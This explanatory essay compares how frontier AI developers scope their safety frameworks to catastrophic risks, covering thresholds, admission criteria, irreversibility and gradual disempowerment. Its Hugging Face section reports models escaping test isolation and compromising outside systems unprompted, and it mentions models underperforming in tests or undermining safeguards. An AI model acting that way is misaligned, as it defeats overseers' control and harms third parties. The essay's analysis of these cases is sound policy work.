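# Why AI developers limit their frontier safety frameworks to catastrophic risks

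## What frontier safety frameworks are and which harms they cover

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable, or "frontier", models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, each publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve frameworks. The other nine are from Meta (Frontier AI Framework), Microsoft (Frontier Governance Framework), xAI (Risk Management Framework), Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic.

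The first common element METR lists in these policies is a set of thresholds at which particular capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". Because the risk must be severe, the frameworks don't cover harms such as a scam email, a leaked medical record or a biased hiring recommendation. These may hurt somebody badly, and the developer may well have staff and rules to deal with them, but they don't affect the decision under the framework to release a model or hold it back.

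Developers give several separate reasons for limiting their frameworks to the most serious harms, and these reasons would not all exclude the same harms.

### Origins

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* traces the idea of frontier safety frameworks to a proposal for "responsible scaling policies" by METR, an organization outside the companies, and Anthropic adopted the name. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023, and the company has revised it eight times since.

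OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework's "central thesis" was that protection from catastrophic AI risk requires "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". OpenAI issued version 2 in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the changes as the first since the framework's launch.

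Google DeepMind (2024) released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework covers risks in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. AI companies also jointly made the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google DeepMind (2025) called an important step towards common standards.

### How a framework works

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets out every step in how the company decides which risks to track. OpenAI first chooses risk areas and writes a threat model for each, an account of how a particular ability could lead to a particular harm. For this it draws on internal research, outside experts, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the U.S. government. Areas that meet the admission criteria become Tracked Categories, and OpenAI tests for them at every deployment that the framework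 covers. The three current categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself.

OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires stronger protections. A model reaches the High threshold when it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold when it would open a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat on the level of the deadliest and most transmissible known agents, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process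 without human intervention.

OpenAI then tests its models, running quick, repeatable evaluations often and deeper studies occasionally. It tries to elicit each model's full capabilities, because a model that underperforms in testing could be wrongly judged to fall below the threshold.

OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Version 2 does not specify those safeguards, and for all three categories it requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until the company has worked them out. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

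Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic describes its threat models, the evidence about what its models can do, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The policy still has capability thresholds, but since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to put every matching safeguard in place regardless of what its competitors do. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

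Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a second kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the addition but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

The other two companies work in much the same way. Each developer chooses which harms to cover, chooses the tests and judges the results. Anthropic invites outside reviewers, and requires itself to use at least one when a report covers very capable models and its public version omits important information. But those reviewers comment on a report Anthropic has already drafted, after it has chosen which threats to include. Outsiders who want to know why a framework covers one harm and not another must rely mainly on the developer's own explanation.

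### How grave a harm must be

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" and attaches no figure to it. The term covers the worst that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic says it intends the plain meaning of the words, not a statutory definition. Its table of thresholds does give a scale for novel weapons, covering those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from "high-impact capabilities".

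OpenAI has another document with a much lower threshold for harm, the Frontier Governance Framework (which shares its name with Microsoft's policy). OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with California's and the European Union's rules on advanced AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The compliance document's scope includes the risk of a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Both texts use the phrase "severe harm", but their dollar thresholds differ by a factor of hundreds.

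| Document | The gravest harm, as the developer defines it | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, v3.4 (8 July 2026) | "Catastrophic risk": the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
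| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, v2 (15 April 2025) | "Severe harm": thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026; compliance document) | "Systemic risk": includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from one incident | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
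| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, v3.1 (17 April 2026) | "Severe risks" from high-impact capabilities | Began in 2024 with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research; v3.1 merges misalignment with machine-learning research |

Suppose someone used an AI model to shut down a chain of hospitals, killing two hundred people and causing $5 billion in damage. The event would count under OpenAI's compliance document. It would fall short of severe harm as the Preparedness Framework defines it, and it would be much less severe than Anthropic's examples.

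A framework with a high bar can still offer some protection against such an attack, because it restrains an ability, and the ability to do enormous damage usually includes the ability to do less. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, for example, concerns models that could automate and scale up the volume of *existing* cyberattacks, most of which individually do far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The high bar leaves a larger gap in protection against harms that no tracked ability would produce, such as biased hiring, which safeguards against bioweapons do nothing to prevent.

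### Anthropic's missing cyberattack threshold

The lists differ most clearly on hacking. OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity as one of its three categories since version 2, and Google DeepMind included it from the start. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's table is for cyberattacks.

Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The third concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, being used where people rely on AI so heavily that sabotage could substantially and irreversibly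 raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is probably the reason.

Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for leaving out cyberattacks, but it can still cover them in its Risk Reports. Each report must cover at least the four threats in the table and state the criteria Anthropic uses to decide which catastrophic risks to assess.

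The definition does not explain the gap very convincingly. Existential threats are a higher bar than hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, but "fundamental destabilization of global systems" would fairly describe a successful attack on power grids or payment networks. Claude is not harmless in this respect either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, from August 2026, reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. Those breaches do not show that a model could destabilize global systems, but they make the absence of a stated reason harder to overlook.

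### OpenAI's five admission criteria

OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about how a harm gets onto its list. It treats a capability as a Tracked Category only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
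4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or no feasible measure can prevent it from running its course.

In a footnote OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed these criteria, without saying which of them it borrowed.

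A risk has to meet all five criteria, so severity alone does not qualify it. A nuclear attack would be catastrophic, for example, but OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological capability among its Research Categories, a second list of areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. OpenAI says that areas on this list either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against something else. In its compliance document, OpenAI adds that the necessary nuclear expertise is classified, that fissile material and specialized equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The other Research Categories are a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, its ability to survive and replicate independently, its tendency to underperform deliberately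 in tests, and its tendency to undermine safeguards.

Self-improvement fits the criteria less obviously, because faster AI research does not directly cause severe harm. The harm would come one or more steps later, and OpenAI describes the consequences as hard to predict. OpenAI still made self-improvement a separate Tracked Category in version 2, saying that it presents "a distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", namely that AI research could accelerate beyond the company's ability to notice and control new dangers. The criteria therefore leave room for judgment. A strict reader could ask for a more definite threat model, but OpenAI evidently did not think it should wait for one. By contrast, it dropped persuasion from the tracked list in the same revision because it did not fit the criteria, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework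 2.0*.

"Catastrophic" is thus only a rough description of what these frameworks cover. OpenAI requires a harm to be catastrophic, but its other four criteria account for many of the exclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's planned revision

OpenAI has said that it will change the framework. The announcement followed an incident in July 2026, when the company was internally testing its models' hacking ability with safeguards reduced to reveal the full extent of the risk. The models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July.

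On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical was the level for which version 2 had specified no safeguards.

Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios described the change in stronger terms, as a rewrite, and so did Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios also described most of the framework as dating back to 2023, which understates how much version 2 changed. For example, the five criteria draw on a Meta document that OpenAI called "recent"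 in April 2025.

The changes in the August post concern how OpenAI protects itself while training and testing models. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. It announced no change to the harms the framework covers.

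No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared, so the April 2025 text still determines which harms the framework covers. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the existing framework to designate Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews between stages of development but doesn't introduce a version 3.

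The incident also shows that a small harm can matter to a framework about large ones if it reveals that the safeguards do not hold. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage close to the level of severe harm, but the company responded to the breach by slowing its research and reopening its main safety document. The breach happened during testing, and every later decision in a framework depends on that step. OpenAI had already warned in the cybersecurity entry of version 2 that models able to bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and mitigate all other risks.

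### The reasons that developers state

Developers give seven reasons for a narrow scope. Some appear in the frameworks themselves, and others appear only in posts or on web pages.

- The gravest risks deserve the most attention. OpenAI says in the Preparedness Framework that it set a high bar so that such risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025), in the post that introduced version 3.0, said that its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". Anthropic speaks in its policy of "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most".
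- Some harms leave no time or means for repair. OpenAI states this as its fifth criterion.
- Frontier AI should make a real difference to the danger. OpenAI again, under the heading "net new".
- A developer needs to be able to measure what it promises to control. OpenAI makes this a criterion for admission. Anthropic uses the argument more narrowly, to explain why it evaluates automated research in AI and not yet in fields such as energy or robotics.
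- Governments and other developers should be able to take up the framework. Anthropic wants risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and Google DeepMind hopes to contribute to common standards. Neither company ties this aim expressly to leaving out lesser harms.
- A framework that covered everything would lose its focus. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that it does not want to expand it to meet every obligation. The announcement of version 2, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".
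- Other policies and teams deal with other harms. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy, the rules for its customers, and to its research on societal impacts. OpenAI refers to a wider "safety stack" that also covers harms below the bar, and Google DeepMind says that its framework complements Google's other responsibility and safety practices.

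## Severity and irreversibility

Developers often cite the size of a harm and the difficulty of repairing it together when explaining why it belongs in a frontier safety framework, but these are separate reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains the special treatment of a few risks partly by their scale and partly by effects that "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered". An enormous harm can still leave years in which to correct it, and a harm to one person can be permanent. The size of a harm affects how much of its attention a developer should give it, while irreversibility affects when the developer has to act.

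### Attention in proportion to size

OpenAI argues for a high bar on the grounds that the gravest risks should get attention to match their magnitude. The strongest form of this argument is that attention is limited. Only so many people at a company can write threat models and run difficult tests, and senior managers can weigh only so many warnings before a release. Everyday harms also attract attention without a framework, because they produce complaints, lawsuits and news stories. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would produce none of these until it was under way. OpenAI makes a related point about its threat models, saying that it learns a good deal about existing risks from past deployments, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

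In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the ways AI could cause them. It said this would let it concentrate on "the most urgent catastrophic outcomes", meaning cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and avoid spreading its efforts across many theoretical risks. That is a good reason to set aside far-fetched dangers, but a weaker one to leave out fraud or biased hiring, which are real risks even though they are less severe than a pandemic.

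"Magnitude" is also somewhat ambiguous. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. A developer that ranks risks by the size of the event will put a disaster ahead of a common but smaller harm, however unlikely the disaster is, while one that multiplies by probability may find the two equal. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a size but no probability. Unlike the thresholds in the company's compliance document, it also does not require the deaths to occur in a single incident. Read literally, the definition would include a product flaw that killed several thousand people one at a time.

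The principle that attention should be proportionate to severity supports ranking risks more readily than excluding some of them. A company could follow this principle by giving bioweapons a hundred times as much attention as fraud, and still keep fraud in its framework. To justify leaving fraud out, the company also has to argue that someone else is dealing with it, or that covering more risks would distract from the gravest ones.

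### Time to respond

A developer can wait for evidence of a harm before responding if people can correct the harm after it appears. Otherwise, only what the developer did beforehand will help. OpenAI lists "instantaneous or irremediable" among its criteria without giving this or any other rationale, and Meta explains only that its criteria as a set make the framework "implementable" and its decisions "evidence-led".

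Hazard A kills 1,000 people in the first year. Countermeasures then cut the toll by 90 percent, to 100 a year, so it kills 1,900 people in ten years. Hazard B has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an event that kills 100,000 people and can happen only once. The chance of that event within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.56 percent, so the expected toll is about 9,560. Both hazards start at 1,000 expected deaths a year, but over the decade B's expected toll is about five times A's.

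The whole difference comes from the response to A. Preparing in advance also saves more lives against B than against A. Having the countermeasures against A ready on the first day would save another 900 lives, while halving the yearly chance of B would save about 4,670 in expectation. No response could save the 100,000 lives once B had happened.

The order reverses if the countermeasures against A fail, because A then kills 10,000 people. With a steady hazard, however, the failure has to be almost total. Countermeasures that cut A's toll by only 5 percent after year one would keep it just below B. A growing hazard is much less forgiving:

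| Assumption about hazard A | Deaths from A in ten years | Expected deaths from B in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady; countermeasures cut it by 90% after year one | 1,900 | 9,560 |
| Steady; countermeasures fail | 10,000 | 9,560 |
| Would grow by 20% a year; countermeasures halve each later year's toll | 13,480 | 9,560 |
| Grows by 20% a year; countermeasures fail | 25,960 | 9,560 |

A developer that excludes a harm from its framework because people can fix it later is predicting that they will fix it soon enough. That is reasonable for many harms, since a company can withdraw a faulty model and a court can order compensation. But the prediction could be wrong, and a harm that grows while people argue about it can do more damage than a rare disaster, even if they eventually act.

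Cybersecurity shows what early preparation can achieve. In November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla had begun issuing fixes. OpenAI had also sent the maintainers of Linux 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A patch issued before an attack can prevent the damage, while one issued afterward may only stop the next attack.

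### What "instantaneous or irremediable" covers

A harm meets OpenAI's fifth criterion if it is either immediate or irreparable. An attack that shut down a payment network for a week would qualify even if engineers restored every account afterwards, because people would feel the losses at once. A slow harm would qualify only if nobody could repair it.

OpenAI's framework therefore covers more than sudden events. In its AI self-improvement category, for example, one of the two signs of Critical capability is that a model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and can keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI also describes the risk as only "potentially irremediable," which suggests that it does not require proof that no remedy exists.

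"Irremediable" has to refer to the continuing process, and to whether people could stop the deaths still to come. If it referred to individual deaths, every lethal harm would meet the criterion, because nobody can undo any death, including the 1,000 from hazard A in its first year.

Whether a remedy is feasible can depend on when the developer judges it, because many slow harms are easy to correct early and very hard to correct late. For example, if a country gradually hands the running of its courts to AI systems, a new law might reverse the change in the third year, but by the thirtieth there might be no judges left who knew how to do the work. A developer that considers the remedies feasible at the start would treat this harm as repairable and outside its framework, while one that considers those feasible at the end would include it. OpenAI doesn't specify which date to use, although the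 choice decides most of the difficult cases.

Meta published almost identical wording about ten weeks before OpenAI, with "catastrophic impacts" in place of "severe harms". Unlike OpenAI, Meta also required the outcome to have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The week-long payment outage would satisfy OpenAI's fifth criterion, but it might still fail Meta's test because none of its effects would be irreversible.

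In practice Meta was less strict than this sounds. Its first cyber outcome was an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, for example to demand a ransom or steal the company's most valuable intellectual property. One such break-in would harm the company immediately, but it would be hard to call that harm devastating on a large scale. The concern makes more sense if attackers could repeat the operation cheaply against many companies, and Meta did specify a cost well below black-market prices.

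Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its framework, adds loss of control to the two original domains. This harm could build up slowly and still be impossible to remedy because, by definition, people can no longer correct the system. Meta also lists other outcomes that it considers potentially catastrophic but wants to study before formally adding them.

### Harms that accumulate

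Kasirzadeh mainly argues against assessing harms one at a time. She contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The "decisive" hypothesis describes an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs to pursue a goal. The "accumulative" hypothesis describes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse.

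She illustrates the second hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack infrastructure, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this has ended civilization, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

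This is a serious objection to the attention argument. Each of the earlier disruptions might be too small for a framework to cover, yet together they could make a survivable attack fatal. In the earlier illustration, suppose the damage from hazard A weakens hospitals so much that event B would kill 150,000 people instead of 100,000. The expected toll from B rises by about 4,780 deaths, all due to A. A developer that assessed the two separately would attribute 1,900 expected deaths to A instead of about 6,700.

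The objection also affects the timing argument, because leaving a harm to be corrected later makes sense only if it can still be corrected then. Kasirzadeh expects the ability to correct harms to shrink as disruptions accumulate. She describes a wider "risk fragmentation problem", in which frameworks for social and ethical risks operate separately from those for catastrophic risks (she cites Anthropic's 2023 policy), and dangers can build up unnoticed between them.

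A developer could fairly reply that the trigger in her scenario is an attack on power grids, and that OpenAI tests for the ability to carry out such attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also list AI-assisted bioterrorism, another threat in her scenario. A framework that prevented the trigger would prevent this collapse, but society would be just as fragile when the next shock came, and that shock might have nothing to do with AI.

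Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but concedes that this would take significant development, and she leaves open which early signs would show that a society was close to collapse. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as regulators look for risks to the whole financial system, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. Because she doesn't give the whole job to AI developers, her argument supports connecting a framework to other kinds of monitoring more than it supports adding every social harm to the framework itself.

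### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that, unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, might not have a final crash. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need citizens who work and pay taxes.

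If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Nobody has to plan any of this, and each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked. People might even grow richer for a time, which would hide their loss of influence. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food.

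Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people might fail to stop the process even if they noticed it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. They argue that the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, possibly ending in extinction.

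Irreversible disempowerment would meet OpenAI's fifth criterion even if it happened slowly, because the criterion covers irremediable harms as well as instantaneous ones. It would also fit Anthropic's phrase about the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a poor objection to the timing argument itself. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would be a mistake to wait until the damage is obvious. Their argument counts against developers who assume that slow harms can be repaired.

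Developers can also defend the exclusion by arguing that testing models is not enough to manage gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this risk as a process with no single agent and no defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would fall "downstream", in how society takes up AI and in making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues also mostly propose societal measures, including limits on what AI systems may decide, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions, and they say that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough. A developer could test a model thoroughly before release, correctly find nothing wrong with it, and still contribute to gradual loss of control by selling it.

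This is a sensible reason not to make gradual disempowerment a pass-or-fail test for one model. But it concerns who is able to act, and it would apply equally to a mild or easily reversed harm. The downstream remedies are also uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They add that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some forms of regulation.

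Another reply is that the process may be reversible. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes the risk worse. Societies also push back: people organize, governments change course, or some users turn against a technology that others have become attached to. He objects that the scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which would be historically unusual.

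Jedlička overstates this a little. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries on the way to collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate. But neither account includes an estimate of how strong the resistance would have to be, and in the illustration of hazards A and B, the strength of the response determined which was worse. Still, a developer could not cite Jedlička to show that slow harms will resolve themselves, because he expects major social conflict over AI and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced systems could cause abrupt disruption before they arrive.

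### The risk of acting too late

Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's criteria on more practical grounds. He thinks preparedness means tracking risks long before they become problems, and he worries that OpenAI will put off dealing with anything not "yet" dangerous enough "until too late". He had also criticized the "instantaneous or irremediable" test when Meta introduced it.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the test has a sound purpose. If people can deal with a harm after it starts and muddle through, he writes, that is a good reason not to include that harm. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 about the test and considered its answer, that the test "looks engineered rather than principled", partly unfair.

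He objects that some harms leave people with no wish to correct them. He had persuasion in mind, which OpenAI had just dropped from its framework. People whom an AI system had won over might see nothing to put right, and so not use a remedy even if one existed. OpenAI could accommodate this by counting a remedy as feasible only if people would be willing to apply it, which the criterion's wording does not rule out. But this would make the test harder to apply, because a developer would have to predict public opinion as well as technical options.

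Mowshowitz also regrets that version 2 of the framework dropped the first version's category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought of. Version 2 leaves OpenAI to add such dangers once somebody identifies them. This works for harms that leave time for correction, but an instantaneous or irremediable harm may be discovered only when it happens, so the change is hard to reconcile with the timing argument.

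A risk that fails the criteria may still become a Research Category, which OpenAI can later promote to a Tracked Category. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's plan to start work on safeguards before the dangerous capabilities arrive, but he doubts that the thresholds come early enough. He estimates that models would have advanced by at least three generations, and probably four, before OpenAI could confirm that one had met the months-long test for self-improvement. He accepts that this test is only a backstop to an earlier threshold, the arrival of a "superhuman" AI researcher, but he thinks that threshold is also far too high.

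The history of Astra gives his worry some support, but not as an argument against the fifth criterion, because cyberattacks had met all five criteria and OpenAI had been tracking them all along. Yet almost sixteen months after version 2 came out, the company was still working out safeguards for a model that might have reached the Critical threshold.

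## Novelty relative to existing tools and existing law

A harm can be enormous and irreversible without AI having much to do with it, so developers also consider whether a danger is new. In the frameworks, a harm is new if nobody could cause it without frontier AI. In arguments about legislation, a harm is new if existing laws and institutions don't already deal with it, as they do with fraud, discrimination and defamation. A danger can meet only one of these definitions. A scam run by thousands of AI callers might have been impossible in 2021, but it would still be fraud, which was already a crime.

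### The counterfactual test

Under its "net new" criterion, OpenAI compares what people can do with frontier AI to what they could do with older tools, including who could do it, at what scale and at what cost. The company doesn't explain why it uses this test, but an obvious reason is that if a textbook already explains how to make a poison, a model's refusal to explain it does little to protect anyone and makes the model less useful to chemistry students.

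OpenAI's definition of "net new" is much easier to meet than the phrase suggests, because it includes outcomes that are new only in their scale, actor or cost. Few harms are new in kind, since people poisoned, robbed and hacked one another long before AI could help. But if AI lets an amateur do what once took a laboratory, or cuts the cost to a hundredth, the outcome is net new. Much also depends on how the developer describes the outcome. Criminals were already breaking into company networks in 2021, so a break-in described only in those terms would not be net new, but a lone amateur breaking into a thousand networks in a week would be.

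Scale matters even at OpenAI's Critical level, which covers new routes to severe harm "with no ready precedent". OpenAI placed Astra at that level because the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, "without a person guiding each step". Skilled hackers have found and exploited such flaws for decades, so the only unprecedented part is doing it this widely without them.

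### Which year to compare with

Developers have to choose which older world to compare with, and they choose differently even from one threshold to the next.

| Threshold | What the developer compares the model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical (High) | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity (High) | "Existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations; no year |
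| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High and Critical) | OpenAI's researchers, and the pace of progress, in 2024 |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | No dated comparison |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two baseline dates. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology is a world of search engines and textbooks, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons already includes GPT-4. Help that a 2023 chatbot could give would therefore count as AI's contribution under OpenAI's baseline but as background under Anthropic's. This probably makes little difference to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, since a model crosses it only by standing in for a world-leading specialist, which was well beyond the models of 2023. Anthropic's lower threshold has no baseline date, which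 matters more. It concerns models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and that could mean help compared with a library or with last year's model.

Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has 1 chance in 1,000 of making a known biological agent, and each generation of models adds another 1 in 1,000. A developer treats any increase of more than 3 in 1,000 as meaningful. The fourth generation exceeds this threshold if the developer measures the increase from 2021, because the novice's chance is now 5 in 1,000. But if the developer compares each model only with the generation before it, no model ever exceeds the threshold, even though the hundredth gives the novice more than 1 chance in 10.

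A fixed baseline prevents a developer from accepting a danger just because it arrived gradually. It also keeps harms in the framework as AI tools spread. If "existing tools" included last year's models, a harm would stop counting as net new around the time it became common.

OpenAI's wording leaves some room to count older AI models as existing tools. The criterion gives 2021 only as an example, and it excludes "frontier AI", which need not mean all AI. By 2027, a free model from 2024 will be far behind the frontier. A developer could argue that it has become an existing tool, and that nothing people can do with it is net new. OpenAI couldn't make this argument about its High threshold for biology, where 2021 is a firm date.

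Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. To measure how much a model helps, researchers need a comparison group that works without it, and a group restricted to the tools of 2021 resembles fewer real people each year. Even search engines now show answers written by AI. Comparing against a fixed baseline also doesn't measure the effect of one more release. In the example above, once anyone can download a fourth-generation model, an equally capable model from another company adds nothing to the novice's chances, although it still appears to add 4 in 1,000 when compared with 2021.

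### Comparison with rival models

OpenAI deals with that problem later, when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. A rival's model can therefore affect how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's own model has reached the threshold.

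OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

These conditions are sensible, but they only partly address the weakness of comparing a company with its rivals. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, because the other four would remain. The standard of staying "more protective" than a rival also falls whenever the least careful company becomes less careful. The requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk is a better protection, although each company could still argue that its own contribution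 was small.

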